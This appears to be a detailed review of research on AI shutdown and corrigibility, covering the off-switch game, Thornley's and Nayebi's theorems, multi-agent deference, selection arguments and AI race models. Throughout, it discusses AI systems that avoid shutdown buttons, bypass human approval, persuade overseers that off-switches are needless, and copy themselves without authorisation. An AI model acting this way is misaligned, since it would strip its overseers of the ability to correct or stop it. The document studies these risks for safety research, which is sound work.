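*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) tests this weakness with a programming error. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, an AI system learns a person's goal from their behaviour. In Carey's example, the system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The system has a 10 per cent chance of containing a sign error that makes it score the −50 outcome as +54.

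The faulty system rates the risky action higher in both cases, so it takes that action whatever the human recommends. It also ignores an instruction to shut down. The error leads to disaster 5 per cent of the time, which subtracts 2.5 from the average result. Since the human can never gain more than 2, no human strategy makes the system worth using. Although the system is uncertain about what the human wants, as the theory recommends, its uncertainty does not cover the part that the programmer got wrong.

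Carey then hard-codes the system to obey the shutdown command. The human can recommend the safe action and stop the system if it disobeys, for an average gain of 0.9. But if the faulty system can avoid the situation in which the button works, it does so, and the average becomes negative again. Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify rigorously, that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. Engineers would have less to get right, but they would still have to ensure that the rest of the system has no incentive to remove the module, which is a large part of the original problem.

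### Agents that avoid or misread information

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) questions whether an agent will always want to learn what the human thinks. The off-switch guarantee resembles a theorem by I. J. Good, who proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse information because it might be misleading. Exact updating is also computationally intractable, so real agents will approximate it. Neth argues that any chance of updating wrongly creates some situation in which an agent does better by refusing to learn. One such situation is enough to break the guarantee, but the argument does not show that they are common.

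A more practical worry is that an AI might misunderstand the human's answer. In one of Neth's examples, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice accepts nine times in ten, when the booking is worth 45 on average, and otherwise declines, which is worth nothing. Asking is therefore worth 40.5, only 0.5 more than booking at once. If Rob misread her answer, whether yes or no, more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, it would do better not to ask. A more confident agent would stop deferring at a lower error rate.

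### Private information

The basic game assumes that the human knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption but kept the human perfectly rational and the goal shared. In their main example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

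| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code yields −1 on average, and accept on version 2.0, where it yields +2. The overall average is then 1. The assistant can raise this to 7/4 by running old code without asking and asking only about new code. The best possible assistant therefore bypasses its user half the time, and the user is better off as a result.

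The assistant could avoid this by telling the user which code it has. Garber and colleagues prove that if an AI can communicate everything it observes, it can always defer without loss. That is easy when the message is one word, but a coding agent that has read a million lines of software cannot pass all of it on. Partial remedies, such as giving the human more information or letting the two exchange limited messages, sometimes make the AI defer less.

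### Thornley's theorems and the price of patience

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asked how general the incentive to interfere with a shutdown button is. Three theorems in his paper *The shutdown problem* (2024) suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to keep the button from being pressed or cause it to be pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so.

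In the first theorem, as Thorstad sets it out, the agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent has consistent preferences, plans by working backwards from what it would do later, and cares only about the results, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and will try to cause one if it prefers what it expects after a press. It has no reason to interfere only if it has no preference between the two.

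A more patient agent will give up more to avoid shutdown. Suppose an agent produces one unit of value a day and counts each day's value as γ times the previous day's. Staying on from tomorrow is then worth γ/(1 − γ) units today. To avoid certain shutdown, an agent with γ = 0.5 would give up at most one unit today, while an agent with γ = 0.99 would give up as many as 99. The agents with the most to lose from shutdown are therefore the patient ones that people need for long projects.

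Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out how a shutdown request can change an agent's preferences. An agent might generally prefer to continue but prefer to stop when asked, either because the request is evidence of danger or because the agent cares about respecting it. This is a good objection to the claim that agents will probably resist shutdown even when their actions would be catastrophic. It gives less support to a guarantee of shutdown, because it depends on the agent interpreting the request correctly and giving it enough weight, and Carey's faulty system did neither.

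Thornley's own proposal drops the assumption that the agent can compare every pair of outcomes. The agent would have preferences only between histories of equal length, so it would try to do well whether it ran for a short or a long time, without preferring either. Thorstad describes experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins on a small grid where pressing a button lengthened the game. The agents learned to choose almost at random between the available lengths and to collect nearly as many coins as possible within each.

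An agent that is neutral about how long a game lasts can be much less productive than an ordinary agent. If the short game offers one coin and the long game offers a hundred, an ordinary agent lengthens the game and collects a hundred. The neutral agent lengthens it only half the time and averages about fifty. Thorstad calls such losses a safety tax and questions whether the danger justifies them.

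### Designs with proofs

Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt identified three conditions that together guarantee the human does at least as well on average as with no agent. They call these conditions shutdown instructability, and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) restates them. Obedience means that the agent shuts down when told to. Vigilance means that the human gives the order whenever the available evidence suggests that continuing would be worse than stopping. Caution means that shutting down immediately would not itself be harmful on average. But vigilance depends on the human, and Wiener's bankrupt factory owner, who found out six months too late, did not meet that condition.

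Nayebi first shows that no single reward function can make agents meet all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria in every setting of a certain kind. In these settings, agents maximise a single reward and can either shut down for a reward of zero or tamper with their reward to make it permanently higher. Some catastrophic outcomes also earn them a positive reward.

Nayebi's alternative has five separate scores. In order of importance, they reward deferring to the human, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with large enough gaps between the weights that success at the task can never make up for a failure to defer. For example, if the task score lies between −10 and 10, weights of 44, 23, 22, 21 and 1 can satisfy the conditions. Waiting for approval then adds 88 to the total through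 deference, while acting without approval can gain at most 85 from truthfulness, avoiding irreversible effects and the task combined. In a single round, the agent therefore always waits, whatever information each side has.

This guarantee holds for the game described, but only if a human answers every request. In the payments company, the agent would propose each of its 300 changes and wait for an answer, but the tired reviewer could still approve a bad one.

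Developers would also have to train the five scores, which introduces errors. Nayebi proves that the probability of failure in one round is at most proportional to the error. With the weights above, an error of 0.01 in the total score allows a failure probability of up to about 7 per cent, and with an error of 0.2 the theorem no longer limits the probability at all. The limit depends on the largest error in any possible situation, but developers can measure errors only in the situations they test.

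The theorem for many rounds also applies only to impatient agents. It assumes that each safety margin is larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest total score possible in a round. But the margin for avoiding irreversible effects is always smaller than the weight on avoiding them, and the largest total score is more than four times that weight, since it includes three larger weights. Both conditions can hold only if γ is below 1/9, so the agent must value a reward one round away at less than a ninth of an immediate one. The upper limit on the probability of failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds. At γ = 0.1, it is 111 times as high for three rounds as for one. A patient agent of this design might not fail, but the theorem gives no assurance of that.

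### Arguments that control is impossible

Yampolskiy makes the boldest negative claim in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), where he argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI and that nobody has shown otherwise. One of his arguments is a paradox in which an AI ordered to disobey breaks the order whether it obeys or not. This proves that no system can carry out every order people can put into words, because some orders contradict themselves, but it doesn't rule out a machine that reliably obeys "stop".

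Yampolskiy's discussion of what obedience means is more useful. If a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop, a car that obeys literally halts in the middle of the motorway. A car that waits for a safe place to stop is less dangerous but uses some judgement of its own, and one that guesses what the passenger really wants uses more. The example shows a trade-off between direct control and good results, but it does not rule out a design that lets people stop the car safely.

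*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, uses a result from computer science to argue that containment cannot be guaranteed, even if people could state perfectly in code what counts as keeping everyone safe. Turing showed that no procedure can take any program and its input and always determine whether the program will eventually halt. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and does the opposite of what it predicts, running forever if the answer is "halts" and halting if it is "runs forever". The procedure would then be wrong about that program.

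Nayebi's proof about corrigibility uses the halting problem to show that no procedure can always tell whether an agent would ever misbehave. For any program, one can build an agent that runs it harmlessly and does something forbidden if and only if the program halts. Such a procedure could therefore determine whether any program halts, which is known to be impossible.

The result is correct, but it applies to a procedure that must judge every possible program. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes that an algorithm may still solve the halting problem for some inputs. An engineer can choose a program that is easy to check, such as one that takes at most fifty steps from a short list of permitted actions. A checker can also approve only programs it can prove safe. It will then reject some harmless programs, which makes the system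 less useful but no less safe. Stopping a program doesn't require predicting it either, since a user can close a frozen program without knowing whether it would ever have finished. The halting problem therefore limits how well people can know in advance when to intervene, but it doesn't prevent them from stopping the program.

Nayebi similarly concludes that, under the assumptions of his proof, a checker can efficiently verify safety over a limited number of steps. The result covers only those steps, and its reliability depends on how accurately the checker models the agent's environment. Large neural networks are also much harder to analyse than a fifty-step program, so the most capable systems may not be verifiable even though some systems are.

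Nayebi intends the undecidability result for a harder case, in which an attacker has altered an agent in any way they like. No general procedure can certify that every such agent will remain corrigible forever. An operator can often avoid the question by running an agent only if its weights and code still match an approved copy. This check is simple and does not require understanding what the attacker changed. But it works only on machines the operator controls, and only if the attacker has not also altered the program that makes the comparison.

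## What happens to control when many AI systems and owners interact?

In the basic off-switch game, a robot loses nothing by waiting for its owner's answer, but a bank is at a disadvantage if its program waits for a clerk while another bank's program trades.

A simple illustration, which is not a result from the off-switch literature, extends the earlier example of an action with a 60 per cent chance of gaining 1 and a 40 per cent chance of losing 1. Acting at once was worth 0.2 and waiting was worth 0.6. If delay reduces the value of waiting to 0.6 − *c*, the robot stops deferring once *c* exceeds 0.4. Bypassing the human then serves the human better, even though the robot still has the right goal and the human never errs.

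The limit is lower if some of the harm falls on other people. If the owner bears only half the loss from a bad action, acting at once is worth 0.4 to them, and deference ends once the cost exceeds 0.2.

How much an owner loses when their robot waits can also depend on what a rival does. Suppose two owners run such robots, and a robot that acts while the other waits takes business worth 0.5 from the other's owner. If both robots wait, each owner expects 0.6. If only one acts, its owner expects 0.7 and the other 0.1. If both act, each expects 0.2. Each owner therefore does better if their robot acts, whatever the other robot does, even though both owners would do better if both robots waited than if both acted. If the business at stake were worth only 0.3, both robots would wait, so rivalry ends deference only when waiting would lose an owner enough business.

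### Two agents and one manager

Deference can also fail when waiting does no harm and nobody has a rival. Agrawal and colleagues show this using the example of a firm considering two advertising campaigns. Each campaign has its own AI agent, and one marketing manager oversees both agents. An agent can launch its campaign without permission, ask the manager, or scrap the campaign. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60 and the firm earns 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are what each campaign would earn alone.

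Both agents receive whatever the firm earns, so they have no conflict of interest and differ only in their beliefs. Each agent's beliefs about the value of the two campaigns follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 0.48 for its own campaign and −0.48 for the other. The manager knows the true values but makes mistakes, with β = 1 as in the earlier model of a fallible human.

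An agent on its own would defer, because its mean estimate is just below the threshold of 0.5. Asking is worth 0.49 to it and launching is worth 0.48. If neither agent scraps its campaign, they expect these payoffs, with the first agent's expectation given first:

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

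If both agents plan to ask, agent 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching instead. Agent 2 can then raise its own from 0.03 to 0.10 by launching too. Once both launch, neither gains by changing its choice alone. This is the only Nash equilibrium in which the agents do not choose at random, yet both have higher expected payoffs if both ask.

Suppose agent 2 is going to launch. Agent 1 won't ask, because the manager may refuse and leave the second campaign running alone, which agent 1 expects to lose 0.48. The manager usually makes the better choice, but errs often enough that agent 1 prefers not to leave the choice to the manager. If the manager never erred, neither agent could lose by asking, because the manager would always pick the best option still available.

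### When deference survives

Agrawal and colleagues explain the result with a marginal contribution principle. If agent 2 acts, agent 1's own action changes the outcome by

z = f(u₁, u₂) − u₂

where f gives the value of both actions together. Agent 1 defers in this situation if and only if it would defer when alone and considering an action worth *z*. In the advertising example, *z* is 0.4(u₁ − u₂), which has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The single-agent rule allows a mean of at most half the variance when β is 1, so the limit is 0.16 and agent 1 launches. For agent 2, the mean is 0.576 and the limit is 0.36, so it launches too.

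The budget split contributes to this failure. If launching the first campaign replaced the second entirely, *z* would be u₁ − u₂, with a mean of 0.96 and a limit of 1, and agent 1 would ask. Shrinking its stake to 40 per cent reduces the mean to 40 per cent of its former value but the limit to 16 per cent, because the manager in this model makes more mistakes when the options are close in value. Similarly, a coding agent might ask about one large change but make many small ones without asking, even if together they do as much damage.

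Agrawal and colleagues prove that agents who defer when alone also defer in a group if their payoffs simply add together, regardless of their beliefs or how many there are. For example, if both campaigns could run at full budget without affecting each other, *z* would equal u₁, and agent 2's choice would make no difference to agent 1.

They call this result "knife-edge" because a small interaction between the agents' actions can break it. For example, an agent with a mean estimate of 0.4 defers when alone. If running both campaigns earns an extra 0.15, its mean contribution rises to 0.55 when the other agent launches, so it launches too. An agent with a mean estimate of 0.1 would still defer. A designer could therefore leave a margin, but would have to know how the agents' actions combine.

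The order of moves matters as well. Agrawal and colleagues assume that agents choose simultaneously and cannot communicate, but suggest that a first mover might signal its willingness to wait. Under their payoffs, if agent 1 visibly commits to asking, agent 2 does best to ask as well, so agent 1 has a reason to commit. But if agent 2 has to move first, both still launch.

The model used by Agrawal and colleagues has one overseer and gives everyone the same payoff, so it does not represent rival firms. They leave the case of several overseers open and expect it to be harder. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) had earlier found, in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, that designers can induce deference in some groups of agents by giving them suitable beliefs about the game and about the human's rationality. They also studied one case with an attacker and a defender.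 Neither paper gives a general theory of control among competing owners.

### Selection among AI systems

The best-known arguments about rival owners are less formal. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition will spread AI systems that escape human restraint, even if some developers build safe ones. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, because companies use different systems, build new ones from old ones, and copy those that succeed.

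Hendrycks imagines one company telling its AI agent never to break the law, and a less responsible rival telling its agent only to avoid getting caught. The rival's agent has more options and does better whenever an undetected crime is profitable, so other companies copy it or lose business. Hendrycks also expects successful agents to protect themselves. They might persuade overseers that an accessible off-switch is a needless liability, or become so essential to power grids and finance that turning them off would be too disruptive.

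The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites, describes how such a trait spreads:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E[w·Δz]/w̄

Here *z* is 1 for an agent that bypasses approval and 0 for one that asks, *w* is the number of copies people make of it, and bars denote averages. The first term measures whether people make more copies of agents that bypass approval. The second measures changes between an agent and its successors, for instance when a developer retrains the next version to ask.

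Suppose half of all agents initially bypass approval and the other half ask for it. In each round, buyers copy the agents that bypass approval 1.2 times as often as those that ask. If no agents are retrained, 86 per cent bypass approval after ten rounds and 97 per cent after twenty. If buyers instead favour agents that ask by the same margin, the share that bypass approval falls just as quickly. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so we cannot use them to predict which way selection will go.

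Hendrycks's broad definition of "selfish" also makes his conclusion sound more alarming than it is. He applies the word to any behaviour that spreads a system at others' expense, whatever its intent, and even to a system that leaves a worker jobless by doing the work well. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, also applies it to systems that may reduce human control while obeying every instruction, by helping people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors.

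### Who decides what gets copied?

The economist Tyler Cowen objected in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) that people will copy the AIs that please them, and that most people do not look for ruthless assistants. Owners can also reward good results and stop investing in systems that shirk. Cowen asked why Hendrycks had drawn such an extreme conclusion without a formal model that included these choices.

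*The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, develops the objection by comparing AI development to domestication. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions, but people control their breeding and have made many breeds docile. Developers similarly decide which AI systems to release and which to discard. Hendrycks had given the difference between natural and artificial selection little theoretical importance, but Boudry and Friederich reply that it matters greatly for predicting which traits will spread. They cite aviation, where safety improved greatly amid fierce competition because passengers and regulators demanded it. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry 2025) extends the argument to rival states, which want powerful weapons but not ones that turn on their makers.

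This is a strong objection to the idea that markets will produce machines that defy their owners, since few customers will knowingly buy one. It is weaker against Hendrycks's example of the two companies, because the owner in that example chooses the looser rule. An owner will also prefer an agent that acts without asking for approval if the delay loses more than vetoing bad actions would save. Such an agent may stop whenever its owner tells it to and still leave regulators and bystanders with less control. Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, since people have also bred dogs to fight.

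The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels also distinguish human-controlled breeding from open competition, calling them "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios in an abstract reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes their replies to the domestication argument, one of which is that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can modify an open-weight model, and even if its developer selected for docility, a platform may later select for engagement or for evading filters.

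Boudry answers that selection by many owners is still selective breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners with different tastes produced many varieties, and similarly diverse preferences among AI owners should make AI systems less likely to converge on selfishness. This holds if owners want different things, but competition can give them a shared reason to want speed, and their separate choices then push AI systems in the same direction.

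Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, expect a trade-off between usefulness and controllability. They add that breeders can judge complex AI systems only by outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. Hendrycks similarly observes that a system may spread because it appears useful when it is not. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also selected on outward behaviour for millennia, without understanding genetics. But unlike a dog's hidden flaw, which usually endangers only the people near it, a flaw in a popular model is present in every copy.

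Boudry and Friederich also consider a system that behaves well only because it recognises how people are selecting systems. They object that such a system must already have selfish aims to hide, so selection does not explain where those aims came from. This is a fair criticism of Hendrycks's account, but, as they acknowledge, it does not rule out deception that arises in some other way.

### Systems that copy themselves

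Both sides agree that the danger would be much greater if AI systems could reproduce without human permission, which Boudry and Friederich call "going feral". Selection would then favour systems that were good at surviving and spreading. Boudry and Friederich expect that over many generations such systems might resist being switched off.

Incomplete control could make matters worse. Müller and his colleagues compare it to antibiotics, which kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. Suppose a rare variant of a self-replicating program hides well and makes up 1 per cent of the population. If a clean-up removes 99 per cent of ordinary copies but only half of the variant, the variant then makes up about a third of those left. This selection happens only if some copies survive and pass on what helped them to hide, so switching off every copy would end it.

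Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting and copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in host computers. They acknowledge that copying alone isn't evolution, since the copies must also vary and pass on their differences. Boudry thinks self-replicating AI will probably escape eventually, by accident or through malice, but expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. He supports a ban on releasing such systems.

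Müller and his colleagues want humans to keep "absolute and complete" centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. That would require authority over every developer and every holder of an open-weight model. Rana and Singh (2026) add in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeding and open competition until someone defines measurable thresholds for it.

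### Failure without a rogue system

Hendrycks's argument depends on AI systems acquiring undesirable traits. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), an essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes how people could lose control even if no single system went rogue. "Multipolar" means that there are many powerful actors and none dominates.

In Critch's main story, companies adopt software that recommends business decisions, then let it manage their staff, and eventually automate almost everything. The most automated companies outcompete the rest and trade increasingly with one another. People can no longer tell whether this activity benefits them. By the time they are certain that it does not, they depend too heavily on the companies to stop them, and industry is using up resources that humans need but machines do not, such as drinking water. Later writers call this kind of slow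 loss of influence gradual disempowerment.

Critch calls the cause a "robust agent-agnostic process", one that continues even if someone replaces or removes any one participant. Suppose ten automated factories draw water from the same river, and each has a system that stops when its owner tells it to. If one owner shuts down a factory, the other nine take its customers and pump more water, so no owner can save the river alone even though every system is corrigible.

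One can object that the owners need water too, so AI systems that served them well would warn them about the river and help them negotiate a limit. A catastrophe would then suggest that the systems were pursuing production at the expense of what their owners wanted, which would be a failure of the individual systems.

But a warning does not change the owners' incentives. Each may know that the river is running dry and still profit by pumping while others cut back. A government can solve this problem by limiting how much water every factory takes, if it can measure their use and punish violators. Critch's story describes a possible failure and gives no estimate of how often governments would fail to step in. Intervention would be hardest if the factories were in rival countries, because no government has authority over all of them.

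## Why would a race lead developers to spend less on control?

Like the factory owners in Critch's story, an AI developer may know that caution protects everyone and still gain by being less cautious than its rivals. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) calculated how large this effect could be in a simple race to build the first powerful AI. They use "safety" to mean any precaution that makes an AI disaster less likely, which includes spending on control.

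### The 2013 model

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* measures enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 the teams do not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

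A team without rivals would choose complete safety, because it would gain nothing by finishing sooner. Any lower level of safety in the model therefore comes from competition. How far safety falls depends partly on μ, the upper limit on a team's capability. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which is enough to win most races if capabilities lie between 0 and 0.5, but matters much less if they lie between 0 and 10.

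In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the situation in AI research in 2013, when groups knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. With no knowledge of capabilities, all the teams choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it, since the AI succeeds with probability *s* either way and success is worth *e* more if it is the team's own. The benefit of the cut is therefore ε*se*/μ. The cost is the extra danger in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/*n*. The two are equal when

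s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least *en*, the teams choose complete safety. The factor 1/μ is the extra chance of winning that a team gets for each unit of safety it gives up, a slope that Dafoe calls competitive pressure.

With five teams, μ = 2 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the race ends in disaster 60 per cent of the time. Every team would do better if all five chose complete safety, because each would then have a one-in-five chance of a prize worth 1, for an expected payoff of 0.2. But if one team cut its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning would rise to 25 per cent and its expected payoff to 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. The other teams have the same reason to cut, and at the Nash equilibrium of 0.4, each team's expected payoff is only 0.08.

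### What the teams know

If each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rivals', a strong team can take more precautions than a weak one and still compete. The equilibrium level of safety is *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. For two teams with μ = 2 and *e* = 1, safety is *x*/2. The more capable team always wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 1/3.

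If the teams know everyone's capability, only the gap Δ between the top two matters. To overtake a leader who chooses safety *s*, the second team must choose slightly less than *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*. When *e* = 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent risk of disaster. A leader who is at least 1 ahead can choose complete safety without being overtaken.

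Averaging over all possible capabilities gives these risks:

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| No capabilities | 1 − μ/(*en*) if μ < *en*; otherwise 0 |
| Its own capability | 1 − *n*μ/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] if μ < *en* − *e* + 1; otherwise (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)μⁿ] |
| Every team's capability | 1 − μ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] if μ < *e*; otherwise the same plus (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ] |

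For μ = 2, they come to:

| | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

Information about capability raises the risk because it lets a team tell when taking fewer precautions will help it win. A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals' must set its precautions for an average race. A team that knows it is weak takes large risks, and it wins if its rivals are even weaker. When everyone's capability is public, a leader with a rival close behind knows that it must cut its precautions to stay ahead.

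When capability matters a great deal, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge. Under private knowledge, the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak, whereas under public knowledge it is enough for the top two teams to be close in capability. With two teams, μ = 10 and *e* = 1, the risk is 1.3 per cent if capabilities are private and 9.7 per cent if they are public. Adding three more teams lowers the private figure to 0.5 per cent, because all five are less likely to be weak, but raises the public figure to 22 per cent. Private knowledge can also be more dangerous than public knowledge. With two teams and μ and *e* both at 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent if capabilities are private and 67 per cent if they are public.

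### Luck and the chance to respond

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

e^(mk₁)/(e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where e is here the base of natural logarithms and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. When *m* is 0 the race is a lottery. A lead of 0.5 wins 73 per cent of the time when *m* is 2 and 99 per cent of the time when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes the two-team version of the 2013 one.

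More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because the same cut in safety adds more to the chance of winning. Luck also affects whether public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge. In the main example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, it is more dangerous only when *m* is above about 6, where a lead of 0.5 wins about 95 per cent of the time. In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer, because states that learn they are far apart compete less and states that are level gain little by cutting safety.

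They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union boasted of its long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The case shows that a mistaken belief about a rival can drive a race, but it is one of four historical examples the authors chose to fit their model, and it does not test the model's predictions.

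Developers in these models also choose their precautions only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead model two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed, and a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

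If both firms slow to the pace of safety research, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β). A firm that slows alone gives up more, (1 − *g*)α, because its rival's progress still reduces its profits. Let λ be the rate at which racing causes disaster, averaged in a suitable way over the race. If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race. If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, constant racing is not an equilibrium. Between these values, both racing and mutual restraint are equilibria, so a firm that slows down cannot be sure that its rival will follow. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

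In the middle range, restraint can depend on each firm quickly seeing what the other has built. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds. This is the opposite of the 2013 result, because knowing a rival's progress now helps firms deter cheating as well as judge when a small cut will win. Commercial developers release models repeatedly and watch one another, so the later assumption fits them better, at least until one makes a leap that leaves the others no time to respond.

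### When losing control is worse than losing the race

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant work. The model assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that the cost of losing control can exceed the value of winning. Both states do best to pause if that cost is high enough, and both race if it is low. In some cases between these, each state will pause only if it trusts the other to do so. In others, the leader pauses but the weaker state races because it sees a chance to overtake.

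The 2013 model can represent such a catastrophe too, since only the relative sizes of the payoffs matter. If winning is worth 1, losing the race 0 and losing control −9, the payoffs are equivalent to an enmity of 0.1. With two teams and μ = 2, the risk of disaster falls to about 0.10 when capabilities are private and 0.05 when they are public. Fear of losing control makes the teams much more careful, but a weak team, or one with a close rival, still gains by cutting some precautions. The states that Roussel and colleagues describe cannot cut safety by a small amount, which makes a complete pause easier to sustain.

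*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that the risk of a shared catastrophe does not affect rivals' decisions about when to move. This makes sense if a rival will build an equally dangerous system anyway, because a state then faces the same catastrophe whether it moves first or waits. It does not follow if waiting gives both sides time to make the system safer, or if a state's own restraint makes its rival less likely to rush. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Their decisions therefore depend as much on whether they consider losing control or falling behind worse as on how likely they think each is.

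### Safer technology, more risk-taking

Developers who choose how fast to go may respond to a safer technology by going faster. Gan (2026) studied this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, using a model in which labs risk a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. Each lab divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize.

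With *N* labs, a lab accepts a month's delay only if the delay reduces the industry's total hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early arrival helps to win the prize, and π is the prize's share of the total value at stake. The discount rate is multiplied by *N* because each lab counts only its own share of the harm. If the labs chose one speed together, they would accept the delay for a reduction of *r*. In Gan's main example, which has three labs, the threshold is 8.3 per cent a month when they race and 0.25 per cent when they choose together. The racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule they would take 69 months, and the probability would be 6 per cent.

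Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets κ to make the labs race at the assumed speed. These figures are therefore not forecasts. The model is more informative about how labs respond to a change. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent if the labs kept racing at the same speed. But the labs would raise the share of their computing power used for capability research from 50 to 61 per cent, so the probability would fall only to 66 per cent.

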